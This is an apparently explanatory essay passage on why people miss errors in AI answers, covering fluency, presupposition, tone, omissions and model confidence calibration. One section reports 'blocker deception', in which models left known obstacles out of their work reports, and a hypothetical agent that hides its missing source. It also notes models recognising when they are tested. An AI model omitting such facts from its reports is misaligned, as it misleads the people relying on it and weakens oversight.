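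All of the planted defects broke a requirement, so the experiment can't show whether people find errors more often in claims that a conclusion depends on than in incidental ones. Baker and Anderson varied importance, but their readers had no decision to make and their texts didn't come from an AI, so their experiment isn't a direct test either.

### Feeling sure and feeling thorough

Participants in this experiment mostly didn't realize when their checking had fallen short. After 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Someone who rechecked only the tasks they felt unsure about would have missed most of these defects again.

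People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for tasks where people caught the defect and 3.49 for tasks where they missed it. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't spend more time or run more tests than those who gave themselves low ones.

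However, participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, and finding a bug gives people a reason to feel thorough. Finding the defect also affected how long they spent. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they recognised it and 5.8 when they missed it, but the longer time includes the repair. "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" may be a better question than "Am I sure?", but the experiment doesn't establish that asking it early would have caught more defects.

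### What people learned from their failures

Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three. Between rounds, they saw whether their first three solutions were right, and they did much better in the second round.

| Silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluation | 92% | 91% |
| Evaluation of a task-specific risk | 50% | 63% |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
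| Defect recognised | 31% | 54% |
| Defect resolved, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People made extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant to the task. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants became better both at targeting their checks and at interpreting the results. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. The increase in relevant checks could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17), while the increases in recognised and resolved defects are unlikely to be (*p* = 0.005 and 0.009). When participants had produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

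Some of the gain may have come from practice, and some from participants working out what the experiment was about. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". An office worker rarely gets such prompt feedback on an AI's work and has less reason to expect a trap.

A visible failure may have a similar effect for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, and one of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. This would fit the interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 other AI users before the experiment, in which one recalled that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

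But only six people contributed those 11 tasks, so one or two careless participants could account for much of the difference. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure. The researchers treat the result as suggestive, and it needs to be tested in a larger experiment. If it is confirmed, it matters most for accurate models, because nearly every error a user notices will be followed by a run of correct answers.

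### How much does expertise help?

Participants who knew more about programming resolved considerably more silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups are very small, and participants rated their own skill, but the trend is what one would expect, because experienced programmers know where code tends to go wrong and can tell what a strange result means. Even the advanced programmers failed to resolve more than two in five defects. The less experienced participants found fewer defects but weren't correspondingly less confident.

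But people who often handed long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agents' mistakes, and familiarity with AI didn't help in the sprint experiment either. Knowing the subject or the kind of text does seem to help. In an earlier study that von der Mühlen and colleagues cite, undergraduates had more trouble than advanced doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers identifying the parts of scientific arguments, especially warrants.

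Subject experts can still miss errors that undermine a whole conclusion. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors of method and five minor errors in each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training between papers had little effect.

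The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments could have made the groups different from the start. A trial's conclusion depends on fair randomisation, because without it the treatment may not explain the result. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

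Low counts don't necessarily mean that the reviewers missed the other errors, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. But this can't explain why reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors, since they had more reason to keep looking. Most of them either missed the biased randomisation or didn't think it worth mentioning.

People also have the least expertise where they most need it, as with the academics who often accepted AI summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. Similarly, the charity understands its decision well enough to see that the service prices matter, but it may not know that lift service plans often exclude parts, so it wouldn't think to ask whether these two do. Someone who maintains lifts might ask that within a minute, even without seeing the chatbot's answer.

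## How does the way an answer is written steer doubt?

Readers who don't know a subject well have to judge an answer partly by how it reads. People tend to take it as a sign of truth when a text is easy to read and understand. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against a white background. People judged the faint statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the clear ones true more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

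Psychologists have more evidence on repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues pooled 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found that people rated repeated statements truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if repetition made no difference. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is a short, pleated skirt worn by Scots.

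Most of these experiments used trivia, and participants had no stake in the answers. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) gave participants practice in which the statements that were easy to process were mostly false, and they then tended to judge such statements false. So trusting fluency seems to be a learned habit, and usually a sensible one, since people who know a subject tend to explain it more clearly. But fluency doesn't help users spot a chatbot's errors, which read as smoothly as its correct claims, and users get too little feedback to unlearn the habit.

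### Less doubt overall, or less where it was needed?

Polished writing can change which claims people check if it lowers doubt about some claims more than others. Suppose a volunteer at the charity compares the two lifts by hand. Most of the notes are tidy, but the line on lift A's servicing reads "3k a year, old leaflet". A reader would wonder about that figure first. If the charity asks a chatbot to write up the notes, the line may become "Lift A's service plan costs £3,000 a year", in the same style as the rest.

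Suppose a reader of the notes would give the price a 20% chance of being wrong and every other claim 2%. If the polish halved all these doubts, to 10% for the price and 1% for the rest, the reader might check less but would still start with the price. If the polish instead lowered only the doubt about the price, to 2%, the reader would no longer have reason to suspect it more than the other claims.

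The second outcome looks more likely, because fluency seems to work largely by contrast. In *Mix Me a List*, Dechêne and colleagues (2009) found that repetition made statements seem truer when a list mixed repeated and new ones, but not when every statement was a repeat. In *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth*, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) also found that a statement seemed truer when it was easier to read than the ones before it.

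If the same holds for AI answers, uniform polish won't make a false price more believable than the true claims around it, but it will stop the price from standing out. That matters only if the rough patches would have pointed to errors. The words "old leaflet" would have, but a typo might not. AI text isn't completely uniform, since readers in Mei and colleagues' study became suspicious of exact dates and dense passages. The fluency experiments used lists of trivia, and participants didn't have to choose which claims to check, so applying the results to chatbots takes some guesswork.

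### When clarity ends the search

A clear answer may also affect when people stop looking. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen notes that people have limited mental energy and can rarely get to the bottom of a question, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. He suggests that they often rely on a feeling, continuing while they are confused and stopping when the matter seems clear.

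Nguyen connects this with the philosopher Justin Dallman's view that people should rank their open questions and work through them from the top. On Nguyen's account, a feeling of clarity moves a question down the list by making other things seem more urgent, though it doesn't settle the question for good. Someone with time to check only three of 40 claims is working through such a list, and a clearly explained claim may never get near the top.

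People can feel they understand something when they don't. Nguyen argues that real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and explain them to others. A system of ideas can make these things feel easy without being right, and people who design one to persuade have an advantage because they don't have to be accurate. His main examples are conspiracy theories and official scores such as the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life as one number.

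Nobody has to intend the harm. Nguyen compares such cases to an excellent pastry shop, which is bad for his diet whatever the baker intends. Similarly, a chatbot's comparison table, with costs in rows and a total at the bottom, could make the question of which lift is cheaper feel settled.

Nguyen offers all this as a plausible hypothesis. The philosopher J. D. Trout agrees that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, but concludes that scientists should largely ignore it and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community with generations to work in, but people making everyday decisions need a shortcut. Nie (2024) is closer to Nguyen, arguing in *The dark side of clarity* that an experience of clarity can sometimes compel belief.

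A more serious challenge is that the feeling may often be right. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue in *The Eureka Heuristic* that insight helps people choose the correct solution to a problem. If so, it is often reasonable to stop checking when something clicks. But people who solve a problem themselves have done some work that could have exposed a mistake, and someone reading a chatbot's solution may not have done that work.

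A feeling of insight can also make people surer of a claim it doesn't support. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements with one word scrambled. They rated statements truer when they had solved the anagram, especially if they had felt an "aha", and even if the statements were false. Unscrambling a word gives no evidence that the sentence is true. A reader who finally understands how a hydraulic lift works might likewise become surer of the service price in the next paragraph.

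### Errors in the background of a sentence

Sentence structure can hide an error even from people who know the right answer. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", even though they knew the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions would be faulty. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

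People are more likely to miss a wrong name when it nearly fits. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found in *Moses Beats Adam* that people caught the mistake more often when a question about Noah named Adam instead of Moses, who has more in common with Noah. Readers seem to check whether a word roughly fits its context, and many AI errors do. For example, a year-to-date figure looks plausible where a quarterly one should be.

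Fluency may make the illusion stronger. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) found that 88% of participants missed the mistake when the question was in an easy-to-read font, compared with 53% when it was in a hard-to-read one. The sample was small, though. An earlier study had also suggested that hard-to-read fonts help people solve trick maths problems, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no benefit. Printing AI answers in a hard-to-read font therefore probably won't help people catch many more mistakes.

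People notice an error more often when it is in the sentence's focus, the part presented as the main news. In *Moses Strikes Again*, Brédart and Modolo (1988) had people judge whether statements were true. People noticed that Moses should be Noah more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". The first version draws attention to the name and the second to the number.

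*Linguistic Focus and Good-Enough Representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar effect in passages without false statements. People read a short passage twice, and sometimes one word had changed. If "cider" became "beer", they were more likely to notice when the drink was the focus of its sentence. If "cider" became "music", focus made much less difference. So people still register the general meaning of background material, but they miss finer distinctions.

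People are also less likely to catch a falsehood in a subordinate clause than when the same information is the main point of the sentence. Baker and Wagner (1987) found this in *Evaluating Information for Truthfulness*, where they asked people to judge whether sentences were true. One sentence stated that the liver, "which is an organ found only in humans", is often damaged by heavy drinking.

There is some dispute about what focus does. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial Matching in the Moses Illusion*, argue that drawing attention to a word mainly makes people more willing to say something is wrong, including when nothing is. If they are right, moving a claim to the front of a sentence won't help readers tell whether it is true, but it could still get them to check it, which could settle the question.

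### The same false price, written two ways

Suppose lift A's service plan really costs £6,000 a year, lift B's costs £4,000, and the chatbot has A's price as £3,000. It could put the error in a plain statement:

> Lift A's service plan costs £3,000 a year.

Or it could build the error into a sentence about something else:

> The £1,000 a year that lift A saves on servicing would pay for the emergency phone line.

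The second sentence presupposes the saving, meaning that it takes the saving for granted while making another point. Replying "No, it doesn't" to the first sentence rejects the price, but replying "No, it wouldn't" to the second denies only that £1,000 is enough for a phone line. To object to the saving itself, the reader has to interrupt the conversation with something like "Wait, does lift A save us anything?"

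The wording also affects what the reader is likely to check. A reader of the first sentence would naturally confirm the price, while a reader of the second would look up the phone line. Suppose the second reader confirms that the line costs £600 a year. The answer then seems to have been tested, and the charity buys a lift that costs £2,000 a year more to service than the alternative. The answer depends on the saving in both versions, but only the first presents the price as something to confirm.

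Long answers tend to state a claim in one place and take it for granted in others. A chatbot might state the price once in a table, then mention "the saving" in the recommendation and again in the summary. Each mention of the saving takes the price for granted, and may also make the price seem a little truer if repetition works here as it does with trivia.

The reader can also introduce the presupposition. Someone who asks "How much will lift A save us on servicing?" has assumed that it will save something. The news chatbots handled false premises badly, so the charity can't count on a chatbot to correct that assumption.

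### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

Even a badly worded answer gives people something to say when they would otherwise have no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how an available answer affects whether people answer at all.

The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so a language model would have to guess. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, so they could study how an answer influences people without the usual complication that following AI advice is often sensible.

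In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Three further experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results.

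| Last experiment | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting the other two. Without money, showing the AI's answer raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points, as "I don't know" answers fell by about 34 points and correct answers by about 20. So some people evidently gave up answers they knew or could have worked out.

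Money helped a little. When the AI's answer was on the screen, people with money at stake declined more often and were right twice as often. In the two experiments where people had to request advice, those with money at stake also requested it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken money's effect on how often people declined, but found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments.

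Still, people who saw the AI's answer would have done better by declining every question. They got 14% right and 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents a question. With these payments, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who had both the AI's answer and a financial incentive were 73.5% confident on average, which would have justified answering, but only 17% of their answers were right. Larger rewards might make people more careful, but someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to decline.

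These results don't show whether AI makes people more or less accurate overall, because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. Some newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly, though all of those tested failed on the one about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) also describes a separate study in which people underused good advice.

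The experiments didn't vary how fluent the advice was either. Marcoccia and colleagues think fluency may be part of the explanation, but people might also have trusted the AI, or found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one in front of them. Showing some participants the same wrong answers in clumsy prose would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked the answers up. But "I don't know" often prompts people to look something up. If the charity had no figure for lift A's servicing, somebody would ring the manufacturer. Once the chatbot has supplied £3,000, nobody has that reason to call.

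### A friendlier tone

Tone is easier to vary on its own. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style.

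People found false information more credible when the chatbot's style was more conversational, even for blatant errors such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar argue that this happens because a personable chatbot weakens people's usual belief that machines lack the human touch.

Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer, or a button that they had to press before continuing. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may explain only part of their lower trust.

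A friendly tone runs through the whole answer, unlike the volunteer's "old leaflet", so it could lower doubt about every claim at once. Readers would then rank the claims to check in the same order but be less inclined to check any of them. This is a guess, because Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information, not which claims they would have chosen to check. An AI answer may well both reduce checking overall and make it harder to see which claims need it, since its tone is friendly throughout and its weak claims look like the rest.

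### What an answer leaves out

Omitted facts are harder to doubt than presupposed ones because the reader has no sentence to reread, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each one caused the failure. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without several major causes. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

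AI agents can leave similar gaps when they report on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as their predecessor on most tests of this general kind but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

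The rate in ordinary use could differ. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

Suppose the charity gives an agent a folder of documents and asks it to compare the two current service contracts. Lift A's contract isn't in the folder, so the agent takes the price from an old brochure. It reports that A's plan is listed at £3,000 and B's at £4,000, and recommends A. Both statements may be true, since the brochure does list that price, and checking every sentence against the folder would confirm them all. But the agent doesn't mention that it never saw A's contract, and that fact would change the decision.

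The charity is more likely to notice that a contract is missing if it compares the report with its own request. It asked for a comparison of two contracts, so it can ask to see both. This works because the charity knew what the agent was supposed to read. If the agent had also found a notice that lift A's maker was about to stop servicing that model, and left it out of the report, the request would not lead the charity to ask about it.

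## Does an AI's expressed confidence point people to the claims that need checking?

The charity's agent could have prevented the mistake by adding one sentence: "I couldn't find lift A's contract, so I'm only about 70% sure of its price." Readers can't tell which figures a model has low confidence in unless the answer marks them. Developers can have a model attach a percentage to an answer, shade the doubtful words or write "I'm not sure, but". Whether these signals help depends on how accurate the model's confidence is and on what readers do with them.

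### Confident witnesses

People tend to believe confident sources. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when such a source turns out to be wrong. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a court transcript. The witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and in half the versions was wrong about when a thief had left a room. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the doubtful witness more credible when there was one.

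In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from one confident witness and one uncertain one. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they found the uncertain one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people take confidence as a sign of being right until they see how well a particular speaker's confidence matches that speaker's accuracy.

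This correction works only if people find out about the errors. The experimenters revealed them, but chatbot users often have to discover them by checking, and they are less likely to find them if they use confidence to decide what to check. Suppose a model expresses 98% confidence in answers that are right only 82% of the time. Someone who checked ten of them would have an 86% chance of finding at least one error, so the overconfidence isn't hard to discover. But someone who checks only low-confidence answers will skip all ten and won't learn how often the confident ones are wrong.

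Even constant feedback doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen. After each judgment, participants saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, could revise their own answer, and then learned the correct direction. In the first of two experiments, the advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%.

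However, participants gave extra weight to advisers who were more confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate. They gave too little weight to how sure an adviser was of each answer. With the adviser whose confidence tracked its accuracy best, they finished eight percentage points below an ideal reasoner with the same information. The same errors persisted in the second experiment, even though the researchers told participants about each adviser's accuracy and confidence in advance.

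A drop in a chatbot's confidence from one claim to the next might help people choose which of 40 claims to check, but the chatbot's average confidence does not.

### Three ways for a model to show confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities from which it generates text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A low probability for the token it chose means that it could easily have written something else. That doesn't always make the claim doubtful, since the alternatives may be different wordings of the same claim, such as "costs" and "is priced at". A variant is to ask the model whether an answer is true and use the probability it calculates for the word "true". The other two ways are to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase such as "very high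 confidence".

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared all three measures of confidence on six open models. For each multiple-choice question, they asked how confident the model was in each of the four options, three of which were wrong. They grouped answers with similar confidence, took the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and averaged the gaps to get the expected calibration error. Across the chat versions of the six models, this error averaged about 29 percentage points for the probability of "true", 61 for stated percentages and 50 for phrases. The models often expressed high confidence in wrong options.

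Much of the problem comes from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The researchers looked directly at the probabilities of the answers and found that this training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised calibration error by 13.

Models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 by percentages and 27 by phrases. So a chatbot asked "How sure are you?" is likely to overrate what it has just written.

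### How well calibrated are current models?

Calibration varies a lot with the model and the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

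To vary the difficulty without changing the topic, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die and to estimate the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was just under 10%. Their confidence fell too slowly as the task got harder, so it was most misleading when the guesses were most likely to be wrong.

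The best models from early 2026 did better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible to answer, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The benchmark used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averages the results. Being certain and wrong scores 1, the worst possible, while saying 50% scores 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

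Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, at 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and a single volunteer is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

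In a September 2026 audit, high confidence was a better sign of a correct answer from Anthropic's Fable 5 than from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 finance questions, asking each question three times. Answering required combining facts from several documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for every answer, averaging 98.5, but got 83% right. With the same documents, Fable 5 got 95% right when it gave a rating of 90 or more, and those ratings averaged 94.5. With irrelevant documents added, Fable 5's accuracy on such answers fell to 89%, while its confidence barely changed.

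The automatic grader probably made both models look more overconfident than they were, because it rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With irrelevant documents added, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading reduced this to about half. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures may no longer apply.

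### Knowing how often and knowing which

A model's confidence, like a reader's, can be well calibrated overall without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If one in 40 of a model's claims is false and it marks every claim "97.5%", it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give people no reason to check one claim before another.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes between estimating the average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong. The usual measure of the second is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

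Suppose the charity's answer has one false claim among 40, and the model's AUROC is 0.8. Each of the 39 true claims has a 20% chance of getting a lower confidence score than the false one, so about eight of them will. A reader who starts with the least confident claim will reach the error at about the ninth check on average, compared with the 20th or 21st in random order. That more than halves the work, but someone with time for only five checks could easily miss the error.

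Confidence can also be useful for ranking when the stated probabilities are badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving and to estimate its chance for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10%, after predicting an average success rate of 62%. It would have had a better Brier score if it had given 50% for every problem.

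Yet its AUROC was 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with five of the other 70. There were only nine successes, and predicting whether you can solve a problem differs from judging a claim you have just made. But the result suggests that readers may do better using a model's confidence to compare claims than taking the percentages literally.

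### What readers make of the wording

A model's own confidence may not show in its writing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people read models' explanations and judge how likely the answers were to be right. These judgments were much less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

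A hedge can make people rely less on a wrong answer, but the wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with an early generation of chatbots. People relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but…". The phrase "There is an uncertainty, but…", which doesn't make clear who is uncertain, was less effective. In the conversation logs that Biswas and Lin studied, expressions of uncertainty only weakly predicted whether the user would question an answer.

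### Doubt by the word, the step or the whole answer

A chatbot's answer contains many claims, so a single hedge may be too vague to show which ones need checking. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed hedging helps. They gave 192 US adults who didn't work in medicine eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with a prepared answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google before deciding.

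A quarter of the participants saw only the answer. The rest also saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms: a bar with one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind individual words, darker for words the model was less sure of.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
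| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

The shading made people agree with the AI more, with no clear sign that the increase was mainly for correct answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people. If only a few words are red, readers may assume the rest are safe. Some participants called the shading a guide to what needed attention, and others called it "visual noise".

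Scores for the whole answer and for each step made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. The step scores also reduced outside checking. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. The researchers think the diagram showing these scores took the place of checking. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so they weren't independent evidence.

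The sizes of these drops are uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports a click rate for the step group of 12% for correct answers and 20% for wrong ones, which doesn't fit an overall rate of 32%.

People who saw step scores searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%). People who saw a score for the whole answer also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). The researchers found no such difference among people who saw word shading or no scores. So some scores may have helped people choose which answers to check, even though the step scores reduced checking overall.

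Aiming searches better didn't increase the number of correct answers. The questions may have been too hard to answer with a quick search. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right.

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The scores came from an old model, and nobody had tested whether they matched its accuracy, so better scores might help more. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain the results. The study recorded whether people checked an answer, but not which of its claims they checked.

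### What does "85% confident" mean?

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a sign of confidence, with sources alone or with neither. The signs included a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, and wording such as "Plant experts agree".

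The researchers varied the signs of confidence shown with answers independently of whether the answers were right. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. High-confidence answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and low-confidence ones 3.62. People who saw these signs also gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary signs of confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as the answers' actual accuracy did, though both effects were small.

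Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot, while correctness made a very large difference. Trust fell further if the answer had looked confident, especially when it was wrong. This resembles the reaction to the confident witness, but people who had seen high confidence may have had more trust to lose. Outside an experiment, few people are told whether an answer was right, so their first impression often stands.

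Participants only rated the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether low confidence would have led them to check. Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, suggest that it might. One said that confidence could show "how much research I should put in myself".

But the interviewees disagreed about what confidence means, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. If a chatbot says it is 85% confident in its comparison of the lifts, the charity could take this in at least four ways:

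- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
- About 85% of the answer is accurate, so six of the 40 claims are wrong.
- The answer is 85% faithful to its sources, which could themselves be out of date.
- The chatbot has already checked its work.

The last reading could stop people from checking at all. One interviewee said that high confidence would mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But a percentage can still be read in all four ways, and even on the first reading, it doesn't show which claim might be wrong.

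### Likely to be wrong, or costly if wrong

Suppose none of these problems existed, and a perfectly calibrated model gave each claim its own confidence level in terms everyone understood. It gives 80% for the odd-looking date and 97% for lift A's service price. The charity can use these figures to work out *p*, the chance that each claim is false, in the formula for the value of a check, but not *L*, the loss that a check could prevent. If it checks only the claim with the lowest confidence, it will check the date but not the service price, and may still buy the wrong lift.

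How confident a model should be before people skip a check also depends on the stakes. Given the charity's costs and losses, it can skip checking the date if a well-calibrated model is more than 90% sure of it, but it can skip the price only if the model is more than 99.9% sure. If the model marked both claims 95%, the charity should skip the date and check the price. A program that highlights every claim below one fixed confidence level would treat both claims the same way.

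Readers have to pick out the claims that matter themselves, but once they have, the model's confidence is more useful because it helps them decide which to check first. Suppose five claims affect the choice of lift and one of them is false. If the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.8, a reader who starts with the least confident claim will reach the error after 1.8 checks on average, compared with three in random order.

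### Confident, false and load-bearing

The worst case is a false claim that everything depends on and that the model states with high confidence. If the chatbot gives the wrong service price and marks it 99%, the most serious mistake in the answer looks like the safest claim. A reader who saw no confidence marks might have checked the price by chance.

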